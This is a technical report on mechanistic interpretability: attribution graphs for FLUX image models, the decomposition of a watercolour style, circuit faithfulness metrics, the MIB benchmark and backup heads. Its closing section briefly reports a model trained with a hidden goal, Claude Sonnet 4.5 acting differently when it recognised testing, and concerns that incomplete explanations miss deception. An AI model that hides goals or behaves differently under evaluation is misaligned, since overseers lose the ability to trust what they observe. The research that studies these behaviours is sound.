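Joint attention links the two streams, so the same formula covers a text feature that affects an image feature.

One backward pass computes all the edges into one node. At the resolution used, the image stream has 1,024 positions, so tracing every feature at every position would take far too long. The software instead starts at the target and repeatedly traces the 50 features that seem to influence the target most, stopping after 1,000 passes, or about 40 minutes. It groups the features it never reached into extra error nodes.

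For image features, this gives a median of about 10,000 nodes. The software then sums each feature's contributions across all positions, which reduces the graph to about 900 nodes but can hide a feature whose contribution to the target is positive in one position and negative in another. Finally, it prunes the graph with much the same thresholds as for language models, but separately for each stream, so that one doesn't crowd out the other. This leaves about 310 nodes and 16,000 edges. The researchers still group the important features into supernodes themselves.

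### The prompt matters most at the start

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four steps and measured how much of the influence in each graph came from the text stream. They repeated this in two other models at matching noise levels:

| Noise remaining | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 75% | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
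| About 50% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 25% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The text's share is high at the start, as expected, because the image stream contains only noise then. It falls quickly in the two FLUX models but lasts much longer in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Interventions in FLUX.1 schnell supported this pattern. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 images, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none. On one watercolour prompt, suppressing the text features for watercolour also removed the style only when done during the first two steps.

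That seems to clash with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that style edits work best midway through generation, but the two experiments intervened in different places. Mazur and colleagues suppressed features in the text stream, which may have little effect once the image stream contains the style. Tinaz and colleagues added style directly to the image activations, so their edit didn't depend on the text. The models also differ, and one watercolour prompt is not enough to show when FLUX fixes a style.

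### Breaking watercolour into parts

Watercolour is the clearest published example of splitting an image style into smaller parts. Mazur and colleagues compared prompts with and without the style and found a watercolour feature in layer 11 of the image stream. They then traced what activates it. The graph contained no features for the object in the picture, which suggests that this feature represents the style and not the subject. They identified five stylistic parts:

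- Three features in the image stream, in layers 8, 9 and 10. They include one for clouds and steam and one for bright, many-coloured things such as flags and coloured pencils.
- A text feature in layer 7 for words such as "light haze" and "smoke".
- A text feature in layer 6 for phrases such as "pastel-colored" and "lavender-colored".

These features match how a person might describe a watercolour: soft edges, pale tints and mixed colours. The pastel and haze features can also be useful for other images, such as a hazy photograph of a foggy morning. In this report's terms, the watercolour look is the large-scale behaviour, the layer-11 feature and its inputs are a functional part of the mechanism, and the pastel feature is a smaller part within that. A researcher could split the pastel feature again by making it the target of a new graph, but the published analysis stops here.

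To test the decomposition, the researchers steered all five parts together on the prompt "a cat, watercolor painting". Suppressing the parts made the picture more like a realistic portrait, while amplifying them gave looser washes and spills of colour, and the subject was still a cat in both cases.

This shows that the five parts together affect the style, but not that each of them does. The result could look the same if the pastel feature alone caused the change. Steering the parts separately would show whether the haze feature softens edges and the pastel feature changes the palette, as their labels suggest. The published images come from one prompt. This case was also not part of the study's blind evaluation, in which annotators judged images without knowing which intervention had produced them. Mazur and colleagues call it an illustration rather than a measured effect.

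A similar analysis of reflections has better evidence. A feature in layer 12 is active on reflections in water and mirrors, and the dominant source in its graph was a reflection feature in layer 11. The researchers suppressed each feature in 85 images, and an annotator judged the results without knowing which feature had been suppressed. Suppressing the layer-11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 images, and the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of them. Suppressing the layer-12 feature removed or weakened it in 48, but the water or mirror stayed intact in only 18. Suppressing two layer-11 features with much less influence changed none of the images. Tracing back one layer therefore identified a feature more specific to reflections. Ratings by a vision-language model showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

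### Colour at a fixed budget

Colour is easier to score than a style such as watercolour. FLUX often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for a "red" image feature, text features for "stop sign" push towards red and those for "white" push against it, but the "stop sign" features often have the stronger effect.

Suppressing the red feature alone fixed a minority of images on three prompts of this kind. Suppressing three of its text sources as well fixed 26 to 30 images out of 30 on each prompt. But this intervention changed four features instead of one, so it might have worked better because it changed more.

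Mazur and colleagues therefore compared methods that each suppressed four features. These were always the red feature and three text features, and the methods differed only in how they chose the text features. One annotator judged 240 images per method, from eight prompts with 30 random seeds each.

| How the three extra features were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
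| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the right colour 5.4 percentage points more often than co-activation, but this difference is not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects, with a gap of 7.9 points. This advantage is also uncertain, because the gap was only 2.5 points when measured with the vision-language model, which is not significant.

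Almost all the damage from the edits chosen using the graph occurred on one prompt. These edits destroyed the object in all 30 images of "a blue strawberry on a white plate", but in only about 3 of the other 210 images. Redness is probably part of how the model represents a strawberry, so removing the association with red also removes the fruit. A style edit may likewise damage the subject when style and subject share features.

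The graph did better in the other two models, though only the vision-language model judged the results there. Where the unedited image was red, the graph's features gave the requested colour in 81.9% of cases in FLUX.1 dev, compared with 62.7% for co-activation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects in both models, but they still destroyed a third of them in Stable Diffusion.

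### What else can the graphs find?

Steering usually uses the features most active on the relevant words, but a graph can reveal influential features that this method misses. For "a baseball bat on a table", some influential features were active on related words such as "batter" and "glove", but not on "baseball bat" itself. Suppressing these context features left a plain wooden stick in 87.5% of images. Suppressing the features for the bat itself did so in only 27.1%, and more often replaced the bat with something else or removed it. However, the raters disagreed about what counts as a bat. The vision-language model labeled many of the sticks as baseball bats, so the first figure was 37.5% by its ratings.

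Graphs can also show which features suppress an alternative. For example, one text feature active on the word "dog" suppresses features for cats. Inverting it turned a dog into a cat in none of 36 images, and suppressing the dog features did so in one. Doing both produced a cat in 13. The combined test also used different intervention strengths, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the suppressing feature.

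Other interventions worked only within a narrow range. Strengthening the text feature for "right" and weakening the one for "left" moved an object to the right in 85% of images. At three times the strength, about three-quarters of the images became unrecognisable. Strengthening features for larger numbers produced more objects, but not the exact number each feature represented. When the prompt already asked for five objects, strengthening the "five" feature raised the average count from 5.3 to 6.4.

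The text stream can also contain the right information when the image doesn't reflect it. On prompts such as "a room without a cat", FLUX.1 schnell activated text features for emptiness but drew the cat in more than 90% of images. Strengthening the emptiness features raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time. A text feature that matches the requested style is therefore weak evidence that the style will appear, just as rhyme information at a newline is weak evidence that a language model will use it.

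### How much of a picture does a graph explain?

A graph in DifFRACT explains the input to one feature, in one layer, at one position and one denoising step. Explaining a whole watercolour would take many graphs and some way of joining them across steps. Even for its single target, a graph is incomplete. This is how the explained quantity divides up on average in FLUX.1 schnell:

| Source | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets |
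|---|---|---|
| Features | 46% | 84% |
| Error terms | 30% | 4% |
| Raw text and image inputs | 12% | 6% |
| Lost to thresholds and pruning | 12% | 7% |

Graphs for image features, which matter most for style, are less complete than those for text features. To test the graphs against the original model, the researchers removed single features and measured the effects on others. For image targets, the predicted and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.68, close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found in a similar test on a language model. For text targets, the average was 0.55.

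What the transcoders miss may include a good deal of style. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders and left out the error terms, FLUX still produced images with similar composition and general style. The differences were mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The transcoder features may therefore capture a pale palette better than brushstroke texture.

Like the graphs for language models, these graphs take attention as given. They also cover only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so an intervention's effects pass through another 41 blocks before the final image. The case studies came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. The researchers kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. This avoids selecting only the successes, but it still favours styles and objects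 whose features are easy to interpret.

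## How is a proposed mechanism tested, and where do the tests fall short?

If suppressing a feature turns a red stop sign white, the feature affects the output, but the proposed mechanism that includes it may still be incomplete or even wrong. Researchers therefore score a proposed circuit on several properties, and a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

### Five properties and their formulas

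Let F be the full model's score on some metric, such as the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. Let C be the score when researchers keep the circuit and replace the activations of everything else, and R the score when they replace only the circuit's activations. Barez and colleagues define

sufficiency = C / F

necessity = 1 − R / F

Circuit faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The usual formula, given by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, also takes into account the baseline B, which is the score when researchers replace everything:

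faithfulness = (C − B) / (F − B)

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the baseline is 0 and the circuit alone scores 3.2. The circuit's sufficiency is 3.2 / 4.0 = 80%. If removing the circuit leaves a score of 1.5, its necessity is 1 − 1.5 / 4.0 = 62.5%, so other parts of the model can produce some of the behaviour without it. The two scores, 3.2 and 1.5, add up to more than 4.0, so the 80% is not the circuit's share of a fixed total. If the baseline were 2.0 instead of 0, sufficiency would still be 80%, but faithfulness, which subtracts the baseline from both the circuit's score and the full model's, would be only 1.2 / 2.0 = 60%.

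Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for. One of the measures Barez and colleagues propose is coverage, the share of prompts on which intervening on the circuit S has an effect of at least some chosen size τ:

coverage = share of prompts x where |effect of S on x| ≥ τ

A circuit can have high average faithfulness and still fail on some prompts. For example, a circuit that works perfectly on 80 of 100 prompts and fails completely on the other 20 may average 80%.

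Stability is how little the result changes when something irrelevant changes. For K runs with different random seeds, it is the average similarity between the circuits Sᵢ and Sⱼ from each pair of runs:

stability = Σ_{i≠j} similarity(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) / (K(K − 1))

Barez and colleagues measure consistency across paraphrases of a prompt as 1 − Var(s) / E[s²], where s is the effect of intervening on the circuit. If the effect is 1 on one wording and 3 on another, the variance is 1, the mean square is 5 and the consistency is 0.8.

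### Does a circuit typically explain 60–80%?

Barez and colleagues state that a circuit "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance", but they cite no study and give no data for this figure. The term "behavioural variance" is also unclear, because the survey defines unexplained variance for activations, not for behaviour, and faithfulness is a ratio of average scores rather than a share of variance.

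Published figures don't support a typical range either, partly because researchers often choose the figure themselves. Hanna and colleagues kept adding edges until each circuit recovered 85% of the model's performance. Wu and Barez's circuits for exam questions scored 0.6 at one size, but the score depends on circuit size. The 60–80% range is best read as the survey's rule of thumb.

### Causal scrubbing

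Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about a mechanism instead of a list of parts. The researcher writes down what each part is supposed to compute. The software then replaces each part's activation with its activation on a different prompt, chosen so that the swap shouldn't change the model's behaviour if the hypothesis is right. The hypothesis passes if the behaviour stays the same.

One hypothesis is that a model answers the Dallas question by finding the state and then looking up its capital. Houston is also in Texas, so the Texas features from a prompt about Houston should work equally well. To test this, a researcher would swap in those features and replace everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, including the direct route from Dallas to Austin, with activations from unrelated prompts. If the probability of "Austin" then fell from 98% to, say, 70%, the hypothesis would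 have left out something important.

A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing if one wrong assumption raises the average score and another lowers it, because the two errors may cancel. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two hypotheses that allow exactly the same replacements.

### The MIB benchmark

To compare methods, researchers need to run them on the same tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, in *MIB*, provide a benchmark for this with two tracks. The circuit track covers the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ranks a model's parts or connections, and the software builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the model, the two summary scores are

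CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A good method has a high CPR (circuit performance ratio) and a low CMD (circuit-model distance). A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size would have a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. A second method, with a faithfulness of 3 at every size, would have a CPR of 3 and a CMD of 2. The second method ranks higher on CPR, even though its circuits favor the right answer three times as strongly as the full model does.

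In the 2025 shared task, the best methods had a CMD of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. On the harder set of science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best published score was 0.18, so the methods explained this task less well.

The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) was the official leader in September 2026. It learns to rank a model's parts by keeping a randomly chosen number of them at each training step. Its average CPR was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so most of this lead must come from circuits overshooting the full model. This is unsurprising, since the training maximised the logit difference.

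*Matryoshka attribution* itself points out this flaw in CPR and a second one, which is that the formula gives half of the total weight to circuits containing 50–100% of the model, although circuits that large explain little. A random ranking gets about 0.25 from this range alone, because its faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 across it.

A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, tested the same circuits against their own method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task. *Matryoshka attribution* did better on CPR, mostly through overshooting, but JuntaLearner did better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging 0.24 compared with about 0.92. CMD seems the better score for explaining what a model really does. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises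 a method for correctly finding parts that work against the right answer, because including them early lowers the circuit's score.

The other track uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can find the activations that represent a variable. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better on this test than the model's ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns from examples of the variable. Unsupervised methods may be catching up, since *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes one that beat the other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with supervised ones.

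*PLOT* (2026) criticises this track for mixing two kinds of test pair. In some pairs, copying the activation should change the variable, and in others it should leave the variable alone. If 80 of 100 pairs were of the second kind, a method that changed nothing would score 80%. *PLOT* reports accuracy on the two kinds separately, which is an easy improvement.

### Backups that hide an effect

Removing an important part may do little damage because another part takes over, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. In the standard example, GPT-2 Small's name circuit, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, but the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the name movers and the backups together did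 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The extra damage is an interaction. For two parts A and B, it is

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Suppose either of two parts, A and B, is enough to raise a logit by 3. Removing only one leaves the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 3. The whole effect comes from the interaction between A and B, so scoring each part separately doesn't detect it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that interactions can also inflate a part's score, because ordinary patching mixes the part's own effect with effects that depend on the state of other parts.

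In the name circuit, ordinary patching ranks the parts in the wrong order. *Slaying the Hydra* reports scores of 0.74 for the backup heads and 0.14 for the name movers. When the researchers held some of the later heads at their original activations so that those heads couldn't compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

Gong and colleagues look for backups directly. For a set of removed parts S and a candidate u, they compute

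growth(u) = effect of removing u once S is gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

A dormant backup has a high growth score, while an irrelevant part scores about zero. The scores ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The result was specific to the circuit, since the figure dropped to 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. Adding the heads they found to the circuit roughly halved a measure of its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

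This addresses the problem well, but unlike JuntaLearner, it requires knowing the main circuit first. JuntaLearner scores sets of heads together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones, so its scores can include effects that appear only when several heads are missing. On Llama 3.1 8B, this took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. Preventing later heads from compensating didn't always help, and it lowered all of JuntaLearner's scores on GPT-2 and Llama.

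### Activations outside the normal range

Haider and colleagues object that replacing activations with zeros or averages puts a model in a state it never normally enters. The same objection applies to tests of a finished circuit, because the measured effect could come from the strange state rather than the missing part. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, so its effect exaggerates how much the song depends on the silenced one.

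Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested how much a circuit's score depends on what replaces everything outside it. They scored four circuits for the name task in GPT-2 Small, using three kinds of replacement. One kind was learned constants, which are values trained to keep the model's predictions close to normal.

| Circuit | Average activations | Activations from another prompt | Learned constants |
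|---|---|---|---|
| Traced by hand | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Edge pruning | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The hand-traced circuit recovers nearly all of the behaviour or less than two-thirds of it, depending on how activations are replaced. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the replacement method is also reported, though these differences don't prove that any activation was out of range. To keep activations in range, researchers usually take the replacements from real prompts, but the model then receives a mixture of two prompts' activations that may never occur naturally. Reporting results for several kinds of replacement, as Zhang and colleagues do, is safer than relying on one.

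Interventions that researchers train for maximum effect need another check. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that the training objective can inflate the effect of copying a learned part of an activation, so it compares every method with copying the whole activation. If copying the part has a larger effect than copying the whole, the training may have produced an intervention that changes the model's behavior without isolating the information the model normally uses.

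### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder learns to match an MLP's outputs, but it can do this with a different mechanism. Suppose an MLP has two neurons. One is active on French text and writes a vector u that promotes French words. The other is active on formal text and writes a vector v that promotes formal words. If the French texts in the transcoder's training data are exactly the formal ones, the transcoder could use a single feature that detects French and writes u + v.

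The transcoder's outputs would match the MLP's on all the training data. The sparsity penalty would even favour this solution, for the same reason it favours a combined feature for blue squares. But an attribution graph would wrongly show French causing the formal wording. On a formal English letter, the MLP would write v and the transcoder would write nothing. Low reconstruction error on familiar text can't rule out this kind of mistake, called mechanistic unfaithfulness.

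The Greater-Than task, in which a model completes a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", is a useful test case because researchers had already traced the mechanism by hand. In GPT-2 Small, they found neurons that suppress years before the start of the war and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model and built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. The team then selected some influential features and measured which endings each one promoted for about 100 different start years.

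The transcoder found relevant features, several of which are active just before large numbers in ordinary text. But they looked less like a general comparison than the original neurons did. The most influential feature for the ending "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another had an effect only when the start year was 1711. A third promoted small numbers, the wrong direction for the task. The team also found a feature that promoted even endings after odd start years and was active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons".

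This could mean that the transcoder replaced one general comparison with many special cases. It could also result from the method, since Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt and measured each one in isolation, while the original study combined results from many prompts. The replication is good evidence that circuit tracing finds relevant parts without specially designed experiments, but only weak evidence that it gets the mechanism wrong.

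The best response is to test a graph's predictions in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. In the invented example, suppressing the French signal in the original MLP would leave the formal wording intact, which would expose the error. Researchers could also train transcoders on altered inputs, so that they must respond to changes as the MLP does.

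### Several mechanisms that fit equally well

Even an accurate test may leave more than one possible explanation. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This ambiguity arises whether a researcher starts with the model's parts or with a proposed algorithm.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) used probes to select the heads responsible for a phenomenon called the state sink in Mamba-2, a type of language model that carries a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. A second probe selected almost entirely different heads from the first, and intervening on those had at least as large an effect. A successful intervention on the first set would therefore not have shown that it was the only circuit for the state sink.

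Sun and Toneva's comparison of internal representations can narrow the choice among proposed mechanisms. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. They made 100 models for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, so the outputs hardly distinguished them. Their similarity score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method can show that two models work differently, but it doesn't identify the algorithm in either.

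Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation a part is supposed to perform, then finding an intervention for which rival explanations predict different results. The carry test for addition would be one such intervention. If several explanations pass every such test, it may be reasonable to accept all of them as descriptions of the same computation.

### Different prompts, different results

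A circuit's parts can also depend on which prompts researchers happened to use. Arad and colleagues report that some edges get a positive EAP-IG score in one sample of prompts and a negative score in another sample from the same task. To deal with this, one team in the shared task drew many random samples and discarded edges whose sign kept changing, and its circuits had some of the best CMD scores. What sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn can similarly depend on the random seed, and averaging over prompts doesn't solve that.

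A larger problem is that the model answers most test prompts correctly. Zhang and colleagues instead checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. With average activations as the replacement, the four circuits in the table above agreed with GPT-2 Small on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but reproduced only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. On the remaining errors, the circuits gave the right name.

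This failure barely affects ordinary faithfulness scores because the errors are rare. In one test set, GPT-2 made 225 mistakes on 26,000 prompts, or 0.9%. But the failure also occurs when errors are common. On a set of science questions that Gemma 2 2B often got wrong, a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Some of the difference arises because models are less confident in their wrong answers, so small changes alter those answers more easily. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers of similar confidence, several gaps shrank, but the gaps on the name task remained.

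Adding heads at 63 combinations of head and token position to the hand-traced name circuit raised the share of GPT-2's errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads changed where the name movers attended, which made them copy the wrong name. The original circuit was a good account of how GPT-2 succeeds at the task, but it left out much of what makes GPT-2 fail, a serious omission for someone who wants to understand a reasoning model's mistakes.

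Testing a mechanism on more prompts helps, but tests can never cover every possible prompt. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes circuit searches that use neural network verification techniques to provide provable guarantees. A proof that covers every input in a defined range is much stronger than a good average on a sample. However, it is easier to define a range of numbers or small changes to an activation than the set of all formal letters or all word problems.

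### Chosen examples

Researchers tend to publish the cases that worked. Barez and colleagues complain that many studies use hand-picked examples and don't report failures or how much of the behaviour a method covers. Lindsey and colleagues were unusually open in estimating their own success rate.

To learn how common a mechanism is, researchers need to choose the prompts before seeing the results, report every outcome, and compare the circuit with same-sized random sets of model parts. MIB goes further by keeping a test set that entrants can't see.

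Barez and colleagues also suggest measuring whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

This test is harder to pass with an explanation that is merely plausible. Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists passed an informal version of the test, since they could use the circuit to predict the model's mistakes.

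### What happens when the splitting is repeated?

Most tests apply to one level of description. If researchers split a macro-circuit into meso-circuits and those into micro-circuits, each step can lose something. Suppose the macro-circuit keeps 80% of the behaviour, the meso-circuits keep 80% of that, and the micro-circuits keep 80% of what is left. The final description then keeps

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

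or about half. Every individual step would have looked fairly good.

This is only an illustration, and real errors may not multiply this way. If each level loses the same 20%, perhaps because none of them captures one unusual kind of prompt, 80% remains at the end, but if each loses a different 20% of the original behaviour, only 40% remains. Backups can make the result even worse, for example when one level leaves out the name movers and the next leaves out the heads that would have replaced them.

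Errors can also cancel. Leaving out a part that suppresses the right answer raises the score, as happened with Bushnaq and colleagues' six subcomponents for "her", and this may offset the loss of a useful part elsewhere. Multiplying the scores from separate steps is therefore unreliable. It is better to run the model with only the smallest parts in place and compare it directly with the original.

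### Useful now or complete later?

How much these failures matter depends on what the explanation is for, and researchers disagree about that. Barez and colleagues call the two sides pragmatic and ambitious interpretability.

Neel Nanda and others on the pragmatic side argue that researchers don't need a full explanation to make AI systems safer. They want researchers to study test problems that resemble the dangers of future models, and to use whatever method works best, even if it doesn't involve the model's internals. In one such exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams used different techniques, so the exercise allowed a direct comparison of those techniques.

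Another example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used a steering vector to suppress this recognition and see how the model behaved without it, which didn't require tracing the whole mechanism. Pragmatists can also point to MIB, where a method can top the leaderboard with circuits that exaggerate the model's behaviour. A better score on a practical problem is more likely to reflect a real improvement.

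Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the ambitious side, arguing that a partial explanation can't rule out a hidden failure or deception because either could lie in the unexplained part. Zhang and colleagues' results support this concern, since circuits with excellent average scores missed most of the model's errors. Gao also expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change, whereas a steering vector that works on one model may fail on the next.

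Gao accepts that current methods fall far short of this goal. Gao's plan is to start with fairly loose measures of faithfulness, improve the methods until they do well on them, and then adopt stricter tests such as causal scrubbing. This takes a lot of computing power, and pragmatists doubt that the field needs to reach the goal before it can be useful.

An intervention that works on new prompts and has few side effects may be enough to reduce an unwanted style or behaviour. But a claim that the model has no other route to that behaviour requires a complete explanation, and 80% faithfulness is far from enough for that.
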